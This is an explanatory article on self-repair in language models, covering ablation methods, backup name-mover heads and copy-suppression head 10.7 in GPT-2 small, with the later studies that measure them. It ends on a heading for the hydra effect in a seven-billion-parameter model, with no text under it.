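# Self-repair in language models: backup heads, the hydra effect, and whether compensation has a purpose

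## How researchers disable part of a language model and measure the result

In self-repair, later parts of a language model make up for some of the output lost when researchers disable an earlier part. It is also called backup behaviour or the hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. Self-repair is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers how it arrives at its output. Researchers in that field rely heavily on disabling parts of a model, because if a part matters for a task, switching it off should hurt performance on that task.

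Disabling the parts of a model that seem to supply an answer can have little effect on that answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced the answer largely to three small parts of the model that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled all three at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same model and got a change of about 11%, which is still small.

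Whether it makes sense to say that something in the network was protecting the answer depends on what the network's parts are, how researchers disable them and how they measure the resulting drop in performance.

### From the prompt to the next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. At each position in the text it holds a list of 768 numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Twelve layers then each add to these numbers in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, which at that point is only the original encoding plus whatever the earlier layers have added.

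Each layer consists of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In GPT-2 small, the attention layer has twelve attention heads that run in parallel. Only the heads move information from one token's position to another's. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It then multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at its own position. The matrices that determine where a head attends are separate from those that determine what it writes.

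In the Mary and John sentence, the three disabled parts are heads that act at the last token, "to". On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and their output raises the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues therefore called them name-mover heads.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time and has 3,072 neurons in this architecture. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes each neuron by two fixed vectors. The model multiplies the first vector against the incoming residual stream to get a single number and passes that number through a simple curve. It then scales the second vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Researchers call these operations "reading" from and "writing" to the stream. A "component" is any head, neuron, or whole attention or MLP layer, all of which add their output to the residual stream.

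After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position to a standard size, a step called normalization. It then takes the dot product of the rescaled stream with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result for each token is its logit. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them.

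Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", known as the logit difference. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and a difference 5% smaller makes it about 29 times as probable. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the logit difference started at 2.57 and changed by 0.28.

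### Three ways to ablate a component

Disabling a component is called ablation. Later components still read the residual stream, and, as Oskin points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Researchers therefore have to choose a vector to replace the missing output, and they mostly use one of three replacements.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This removes both the part of the output that changes from prompt to prompt and the part that is always there. Later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero may also be a value that the component never produces on real text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation in its main experiments, but warns that nothing makes zero a neutral state for a component and repeats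 the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays constant. For example, averaging a name-mover head's output over sentences with different names removes the information that the name is "Mary" but keeps the information that some name belongs there. What stays constant depends on the reference set. Every sentence in the original task repeats one of its two names, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which helps with the answer. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed that information too.

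Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on a different text. Because the replacement is always an output the component actually produces, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider this probably the most principled method. Like mean ablation, it removes the information specific to the current prompt, but it also brings in information from the other text. For example, if a name-mover head's output is taken from a sentence about Anna, it makes the model more likely to predict "Anna". A single swap is therefore noisy, so McGrath and colleagues ran separate ablations with 15 alternative prompts and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and ablates once.

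Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that replacing a component's output can do. The replacement can delete information that later components needed, or it can "spoof" them by inserting information that is false for this prompt or clashes with what the rest of the network has computed. To estimate the harm from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that least damaged the model's predictions. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component on the Mary and John task, spoofing caused most of the damage from each of these three methods. The best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean.

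How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model and the experiment. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a 2025 study of grammar in language models, compared the accuracy lost under each method. In five of the seven models, the correlation between the two was 0.988 or higher because the average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. This complicates the early evidence on self-repair, much of which comes from GPT-2 small.

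Oskin tested the components that carried a prediction in a newly trained model of the same architecture. Ablating them changed the prediction in 74% to 81% of cases, whether he replaced them with zeros, means or resampled values. When he kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all the methods on one scale. At 1, a component carries its normal signal for the right answer; at 0, no signal either way; and at −1, the signal for the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation land at different points on this scale for different prompts. The amount of signal removed can therefore differ considerably between two researchers who both report having "removed" a component, or between two prompts tested by the same researcher.

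### Direct and total effect

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can ask how much each component adds to a logit by itself. The one obstacle is normalization, whose scale depends on the whole stream. Researchers get around it by holding the scale at the value it had in the intact run. The logit of "Mary" then splits into one term for each component, apart from a constant. The term for a given component is its direct effect:

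direct effect = (vector the component writes) · (vector for "Mary", adjusted for the fixed scale)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the logit for "Mary" if all other components stay the same. Researchers can compute this number without ablating anything.

Measuring the total effect does require an ablation. Researchers replace the component's output, let every later component recompute from the altered stream, and measure how much the logit changes. This change includes any effect the component has through later components. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues found four heads whose main role is to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". These heads influence the answer through the name movers, so measuring only their direct effect would miss that influence.

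McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in a seven-billion-parameter model, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected the total effect of removing an important component to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the component itself added to the logit and may also damage later components that used its output. This expectation assumes that later components respond to an upstream signal by pushing the logit the same way. If some of them push against the signal, removing it also removes their opposing contributions, and the total effect is smaller than the direct one.

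### Self-repair as a number

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap between the two effects into a definition:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Self-repair is the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, both measured from the intact model to the ablated one. For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation with unrelated text brings that close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If nothing else in the network responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes later in the network have made up for three fifths of the head's original direct effect.

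Other outcomes for the same head show how to read the number:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0 | nothing made up |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial self-repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | complete self-repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection: the right token gains from the ablation |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | downstream breakage |

In the last row, the total effect exceeds the direct effect, as one would naively expect, because later components depend on the head's output and perform worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair.

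A negative result can mean self-repair rather than breakage if the ablated head normally lowers the logit of the right token. If such a head has a direct effect of −0.5, ablating it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, the same figure as in the last row of the table, but here the rest of the network has offset part of the change. Researchers therefore need to know the sign of the original direct effect to interpret the sign of the result.

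The figure is also a net total of every change after the ablated component, in later heads, later MLP layers and the final normalization. If some later components add 0.4 after the ablation while others lose 0.4 because they lack their usual input, the formula returns zero, just as it would if none of them had changed. The formula suits only components that have a direct effect on the final logits. A head that acts at an earlier position in the text can affect those logits only through other heads, so its direct effect is zero. Another head might take over its job completely, and the formula would not isolate the takeover. Rushing and Nanda call the focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

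### The weights do not change

Researchers ablate a trained model while it processes a prompt, and its weights stay frozen throughout. The weights are the numbers set during training, including the matrices inside the heads and the read and write vectors of the neurons. Nothing grows in these experiments, although the words "repair" and "hydra" suggest growth.

The procedure in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. It multiplies each component's output by a switch set to 0 or 1 just before the output enters the residual stream. Setting the switch to 0 ablates the component without changing any learned parameter, and setting it back to 1 restores the original model exactly. Repeating the ablation therefore does not improve the model's ability to compensate.

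A transformer computes its layers in order, so only components later than the ablated one can respond to an ablation. They respond within the same pass through the network, by applying the same fixed operations to a different input. When a later head adds more to the logit of "Mary" after the name movers are ablated, its weight matrices are the same as before, and only the residual stream they multiply has changed.

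## The backup name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair after working out which attention heads in GPT-2 small complete the Mary and John sentence. They ablated all three name-mover heads at once to check whether they had overlooked any similar ones. The logit difference hardly changed, because heads that had contributed little before the ablation now contributed much more. Wang and colleagues named these the backup name-mover heads. Later work has explained part of how they respond, measured how much of the ablated heads' effect they replace, and given some reasons to doubt the name.

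### The task and its circuit

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. An opening clause introduces two people, and the main clause names one of them again, usually as the person giving something. The missing last word is the other person's name. The researchers wrote 15 templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. The two names appeared in either order, so always picking the first name would not work.

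A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out something close to this procedure. They found these heads with a method they called path patching. To test a head, they replaced its output along a single route, such as the route to the final logits, with the output it produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. The other attention heads kept their original outputs. A drop in the logit difference meant that the head normally supplied useful information along that route. They first found the heads that feed the logits directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on back through the model.

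The circuit first detects that "John" occurs twice. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. Four induction heads, also at the second "John", attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They can locate it because two previous-token heads have already written to the residual stream at "went" that the preceding word was "John". Both routes record the position of the first "John".

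Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then carry this record to the last word, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to "John". The record contains both a position and a name, and the position matters more. When Wang and colleagues substituted S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning the model favored "John" over "Mary". When they left the position correct and randomized the name, it fell only to 2.45.

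The name movers, which come next, are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero). With "John" suppressed, most of their attention to names goes to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. Wang and colleagues found that, over 500 sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). They also computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also classifies all three as name copiers, using only their weights.

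Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. The remaining eight of the 26 heads are the backup heads.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. The model does not follow the rule strictly, though. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", both names occurred twice and the rule left no name to output. The logit difference fell to 1.23, but "Mary" still scored higher than "John" in about 77% of cases. Their tests also showed that the circuit is incomplete, because removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

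Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same kinds of heads in the larger GPT-2 medium. One difference is that its main negative head attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which makes the right answer more likely, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small make it less likely.

### The knockout

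Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some name movers, because most groups in the circuit have several heads doing much the same thing. When they mean-ablated the three they knew about, the logit difference fell by only about 0.18, or 5%. They then ran path patching again on the ablated model. Heads that had slightly favoured "Mary" before now contributed most to the logit difference. The negative heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it.

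Wang and colleagues are less clear about how they chose the eight backup heads. In the main text, they describe them as the eight heads with the most direct influence after the knockout. In an appendix, they call the choice arbitrary and say that the eight were those above a 2% effect that belonged to no other group. This rule excluded the S-inhibition heads, which also raised the logit difference directly after the knockout but already had a label. They add that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

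Before the knockout the eight were a mixed lot:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resembled name movers, both in where they attended and in what they wrote.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both, which does little to separate them.
- Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and copied it, which works against the right answer.
- Head 9.7 attended to the second "John". The main text has it copying that name, while the appendix has it lowering the name's logit.

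Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, write the same output whether or not the name movers are working. They run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so their input is the same in both cases. Their effect on the logits can still grow, but only because the later MLP layers and the final normalization operate on a changed residual stream. Any new copying has to come from the six backup heads in layers 10 and 11.

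Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, had made the model robust to missing parts. They did not establish how the backup heads take over.

### How the later heads respond

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of that mechanism, which depends on how heads compute attention. A head computes a vector called the query from the residual stream at the last word, and a vector called the key at each position it can attend to. The better the query matches the key at "Mary", the more the head attends to "Mary". The name movers write into the stream at the last word, so their output becomes part of the queries of every head in a later layer.

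McDougall and colleagues could therefore use the weights to ask what happens to a later head's attention when a name mover copies a name. In simplified form, they computed:

change in match with "Mary" = (what the name mover writes when it copies "Mary") · M · (the model's encoding of "Mary")

Here M is the fixed matrix the later head uses to compare queries and keys. The result was negative for backup heads, meaning that they attend less to a name when a name mover copies it. It was positive for negative heads, which attend more to the copied name.

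In the intact model, the name movers in layer 9 write their output for "Mary" into the residual stream, which makes the queries of the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 a poorer match for "Mary". The backup heads therefore attend to "Mary" less, and copy it less, than they otherwise would. Ablating the name movers removes their contribution from the queries, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it more strongly. The negative heads attend to "Mary" less after the ablation and so suppress it less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair in McDougall and colleagues' experiment.

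In this account, the name movers suppress the backup heads on every sentence of this kind, and ablating the name movers removes this suppression. The account therefore doesn't require a component that detects a failure. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* likewise treats the opposition between earlier and later heads as a regular feature of the intact model.

The backup heads might respond to the most obvious effect of the name movers' output, which is to raise the logit of "Mary". That output can be split into a part along the vector the model uses to compute that logit, which changes the logit, and a part perpendicular to the vector, which does not.

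McDougall and colleagues tested the guess by removing the first part, the component along the "Mary" direction, from the output of the name movers (and of the negative head 10.7). They passed the edited output only to the queries of later heads and held the normalization scale fixed. If the backup heads had been responding to the raised logit, this should have affected them much as an ablation does, but for most of them, the contribution to the answer hardly changed. A separate breakdown of the attention scores into terms also suggested that the backup heads respond to the rest of the output.

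So most of the backup heads are held back mainly by something else that the name movers write alongside the name's logit. McDougall and colleagues did not identify it, and they list this as a limitation. The result counts against the natural view that a backup head detects whether the answer is already there and supplies it if not. Such a head would have to depend on how strongly the stream favours "Mary", and most of these heads seem not to.

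### How much the backup heads make up

Gong and colleagues measured the takeover in 2026. They set the outputs of the three name movers to zero on 96 sentences and repeated the experiment with four different samples of sentences. They added up each group of heads' direct contributions to the logit difference before and after zeroing the outputs. In the table below, the row for everything else is the total minus the heads' contributions.

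| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contribution was nearly as large as the entire logit difference, and the rest of the network compensated for almost nine tenths of its loss. Gong and colleagues credit the eight backup heads with this compensation, but by their own figures those heads account for only about half of it. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, which include the two negative heads. The joint contribution of these 133 heads went from negative to positive.

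The backup heads respond gradually to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time, starting with the most important. The backup heads' outputs grew by 3% after the first removal, 8% after the second and 15% after the third, while those of a random set of heads grew by less than 1%. Ablating a backup head also had a larger effect when none of the name movers were working, lowering the logit difference by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.046 when all of them were. Turning the name movers down by a quarter, a half and three quarters gave the same steady rise, with no threshold at which the backup heads switched on. A reduced signal in the query would produce this kind of gradual response.

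A head's contribution can grow without the answer depending on that growth. To test for this dependence, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented them from compensating. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than with ablation alone, to about 1.7. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the standard deviation across the four samples was 0.37, so the comparison is rather noisy.

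The loss of 0.57 is also only about half of the 1.11 by which the backup heads' contribution had grown. There are two possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. With the name movers gone, the final normalization may scale up whatever is left in the residual stream, so part of the growth would happen even if a head's output stayed the same. Later heads can also respond when the backup heads are frozen.

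### Why the drop is 11% here and 5% in the original

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the logit difference fell by 11%, about twice the drop in the original experiment. They do not discuss the discrepancy, and their set-up differs in several ways.

Part of the gap between the percentages comes from the different baselines. The intact logit difference was 2.57 on their single template and 3.56 on the original 15 templates, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage on the single template. A drop of 0.28 from 3.56 would be 8%. The absolute drops still differ by about 0.1 (0.28 against 0.18), but this isn't much larger than the noise, since the ablated logit difference varied by 0.11 across the four samples.

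If the remaining difference is real, the most likely cause is the method of ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with averages, while Gong and colleagues replaced it with zeros, which also removes the constant part of that output. The sentences could matter too, since the single template always puts the right answer first and the original set used both orders. Running both kinds of ablation on both sets of sentences would show whether either one is the cause.

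### Whether "backup" is the right word

In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup heads were already active in the intact model, despite their name. They supplied 0.57 of the 2.57 there, or 22%, although Wang and colleagues wrote that these heads do not normally move the name to the output. The eight heads put 0.19 of their attention on the right name, against 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues present as an example of a dormant backup, put 0.29 of its attention there. Its direct contribution was small (0.07) and tripled to 0.21 after the knockout.

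Ablating only the eight backup heads lowered the logit difference by 0.30, and ablating only the name movers lowered it by 0.28. On this test, the supposed backups matter about as much as the name movers. The difference is that the name movers make a much larger direct contribution.

The list of backup heads is also uncertain. Gong and colleagues made a second list without ablating the name movers, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it. The three strongest contributors were the original name movers. The five weakest were three of the eight backup heads and two heads, 11.1 and 11.6, that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much more important they became after the knockout, only four of the original eight made the top eight. Freezing this new set caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57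 for the original eight.

The backup heads also contribute to predictions outside this task. Wang and colleagues ran the intact model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, where the model can predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the backup heads raised the logit of the correct next token, as did most of the name movers. Random tokens differ greatly from ordinary prose, and the test doesn't examine names in particular. But it shows these heads copying from context when nobody has disabled anything, which suggests that "backup" describes their role in one task, where three stronger heads copy the same name.

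The "name mover" half of the label has a similar problem. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium a second task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to state the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 were the same as in the names task, and most of the heads that had copied names now copied colours.

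## A head that suppresses words the model is about to repeat

Backup heads account for only part of the self-repair in the Mary and John task. Another part comes from the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the correct name in the intact model and lower it less when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) on ordinary text as well as on the name task. They found that it mostly does what they called copy suppression. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit.

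### Copy suppression in three steps

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text. They write this prediction into the residual stream at "and".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from the stream at "and". Because the stream there predicts "love", the query matches the key at the earlier "love", and the head attends to it.
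3. The head's output at "and" lowers the logit of "love".

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that the model completes the phrase as "love and love" when they ablate the head.

To measure how often the head behaves this way, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated it on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were present: a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For example, in a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the logit of another "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

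### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues also tested the second and third steps on the head's weights, without running the model on any text. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, they computed what the head would write if it attended only to that token. 84.70% of tokens were among the ten whose logits fell the most when the head attended to them. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, 78.24% of the tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed.

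For the attention step, the researchers tested where the head would attend if the residual stream held only a prediction of one token. They computed the query from the vector the model uses to calculate that token's logit, and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself.

The head's weights are suited to finding the word the model is predicting, not the word at the current position. McDougall and colleagues tested this because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to encode tokens at the input and to calculate logits at the output, so the earlier result could have come from the head simply matching similar vectors. In that case, the head would attend to earlier copies of the word it is reading, whatever the model predicted. When they computed the query from a token's encoding instead of its logit vector, the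 match was much weaker.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

These calculations use idealized inputs, and the head could do other things on real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore designed an ablation that removes everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression. The head's output is made up of contributions from different tokens. They kept the contributions from the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages. They then reduced each remaining contribution to the part that lowers that token's own logit. At "and" in the example, this removes nearly everything except the head's effect on "love".

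They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

share preserved = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change in predictions with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

They measured both changes by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The share would be 100% if the stripped-down head affected the predictions exactly as the full head does, and 0% if it did no better than an average output. It was 76.9% over OpenWebText.

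Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from the second restriction. One likely reason is that the head also suppresses close variants of a word. For example, it suppresses "prison" after "prisons", and the ablation discards much of that effect.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in tokens that were already improbable. McDougall and colleagues also measured the change in loss, which is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. By that measure, the ablation preserved 82% of the head's net effect but only 45% of its absolute effect, which counts rises and falls in loss equally.

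The ablation also keeps the head's real attention weights, so it shows that the head acts mostly on words the model is predicting, but not that the prediction attracts the attention. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the logit directions of words in the text, they recovered 25% of the head's effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting two correction factors for each token. Copy suppression is thus a good description of what the head does but a less complete account of how it selects a word.

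### Why ablating a copier produces self-repair

If a later head suppresses whatever an earlier head copies, ablating the earlier head also removes what triggers the suppression. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary", head 10.7 subtracts 0.8, and the rest of the model adds 1.0.

| Contribution to the logit of "Mary" | Intact | Name mover ablated | Change |
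| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name mover | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Head 10.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The name mover's direct effect is 2.0, but the logit falls by only 1.4, so self-repair is −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6. All of it comes from head 10.7 suppressing "Mary" less, though the head still lowers that logit in both runs. Weaker suppression could add at most 0.8, which would happen if the head stopped lowering the logit entirely.

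The same reasoning applies when the copied word is wrong. In "All's fair in love and", ablating the components that copy "love" should lower the logit for "love" by less than their direct effect, because head 10.7 then has less to suppress. In this case, self-repair would favour the wrong answer.

To test whether the negative heads depend on the name movers, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to them with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John", but after the replacement the average gap in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. A head that suppresses both names about equally has almost no effect on the logit difference, so the negative heads' bias against "Mary" comes almost entirely from the name movers.

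In the original knockout by Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Weaker suppression of "Mary" does not fully explain this, because it could only bring the head's contribution up to zero. The head may have begun attending more to "John" than to "Mary", which would raise the difference because the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

### How much of the self-repair this explains

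To divide up the self-repair in the name task, McDougall and colleagues recorded how much each later attention head contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers. Each head's share is

share = (its contribution after − its contribution before) / (the sum of this change over all the later heads)

The shares of heads 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%. The denominator is a net sum, so heads whose contributions fall make it smaller and the shares larger. For example, if the negative heads' contributions rose by 0.8, the backup heads' rose by 1.4 and other heads' fell by 0.2, the net change would be 2.0 and the negative heads' share would be 40%. Dividing by the rises alone, 2.2, would give 36%.

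The measurement covers only attention heads, so the 39% is a share of the compensation by those heads and excludes any by MLP layers or the final normalization. It is compatible with the later measurements by Gong and colleagues, who found that about half of the compensation came from outside the eight backup heads. They did not report the two negative heads separately.

### Suppression with a backup of its own

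Head 11.10, one layer after head 10.7, also performs copy suppression. When head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress. Ablating head 10.7 leaves the prediction of that word stronger, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. This is also self-repair, but it restores the suppression of a word instead of its prediction.

McDougall and colleagues tested for this interaction by removing head 10.7's output from the input to later components while keeping its direct effect on the logits. Head 11.10 should then respond as if nothing had suppressed the word yet, so the model should suppress it twice. The loss rose about twice as much as it did when head 11.10 still received head 10.7's normal output, so up to half of the harm from cutting the indirect routes seems to come from this one connection. KL divergence hardly differed between the two conditions, which surprised the researchers.

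### Removing opposition and adding support

After the name movers are ablated, the backup heads and the negative heads both shift the logit difference toward "Mary". The backup heads copy the name more strongly, taking over some of the name movers' work. Head 10.7, a negative head, takes over none of that work but suppresses "Mary" much less than it did in the intact model.

Unlike most of the backup heads, the negative heads also respond to the raised logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues added increasing amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the negative heads' query input. Adding just the part of that output that only raises the logit was enough to make these heads attend to "Mary" more, as copy suppression requires.

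Head 10.7 suppresses right answers in the name task because the task is unusual in that the right answer is always a word from earlier in the text. Across OpenWebText, the head lowers the loss on average, but it makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better.

### What the account leaves open

McDougall and colleagues do not know what other information the head uses. In the name task, the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to the logit direction for "Mary" influenced head 10.7's attention slightly more than the part along it. They also do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and they offer only tentative theories about why training produces such heads.

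It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to other models. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that best matched the attention test were among the three most negative heads on the name task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, but no other head that fit the description as well as 10.7. In Llama models, they repeatedly found heads whose weights tend to lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, but did not work out what these heads do.

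### Suppressing components in later work

Later studies find suppression in other tasks and models, though it often plays a different role. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) again identifies heads 10.7 and 11.10 as negative heads, this time on prompts about countries. Replacing their outputs with averages that carried no information about the country weakened the suppression in layer 10, but it remained strong in layer 11, so something other than these two heads must contribute to it.

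A head that suppresses copying can appear to promote true answers. If a prompt falsely states that the capital of France is Rome, lowering the logit of "Rome" makes "Paris" more likely. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproduction study, examined heads that promote factual answers when the context contradicts them. It concludes that these heads suppress copying in general, not just copying of false statements. Strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

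Suppression can also help on the name task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, mean-ablated each head in three Pythia models and picked the one whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name. In all three models, this head attends strongly to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", the wrong answer. In the model with 160 million parameters, the head puts 93% of its attention on that token, and ablating it cut the logit difference from 3.79 to about 1.13. A suppressing head can help or hurt on the same task, depending on which name it attends to. These heads need not produce self-repair the way head 10.7 does. A head might attend to "John" because the name occurs twice, and then ablating an earlier copying head would not weaken the suppression.

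Suppression is not always the main way a model rules something out. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied phrases such as "not gas" in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found heads that suppress concepts related to the negated word, but the models relied more on building a representation of the whole phrase, which promotes liquids and solids.

Ahmad and colleagues treat head 10.7 as one instance of a wider pattern. They found individual neurons that oppose an upstream signal in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Oskin surveyed 18 models and found opposition on a much larger scale. He added up everything that pushed against the predicted token, counting each neuron and each separate channel within a head. The total was typically seven times the net push in the token's favour.

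Most of this opposition, however, does not seem to be aimed at particular words. Oskin compared positions in a text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In the six models he tested in detail, the losing token did not face more opposition than other plausible tokens, as it should have if models suppressed it specifically. In GPT-2 small, the downward push on the losing token was 0.86 times the upward push, compared with 0.88 for another plausible token. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, and the same procedure for the other token raised its logit by 1.8. About half of the total opposition in GPT-2 small was a constant that each component writes at every position.

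Oskin's test must have missed copy suppression in GPT-2 small, since that model contains head 10.7. One possible reason is that the test splits a head into 64 channels, whose individual effects may be small even when their sum is large. The other plausible token may also have appeared earlier in the text, in which case the head could suppress both. Finally, Oskin reports medians over many predictions, which can easily miss a head that provides half of its benefit on 5% of them.

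## The hydra effect in a seven-billion-parameter model

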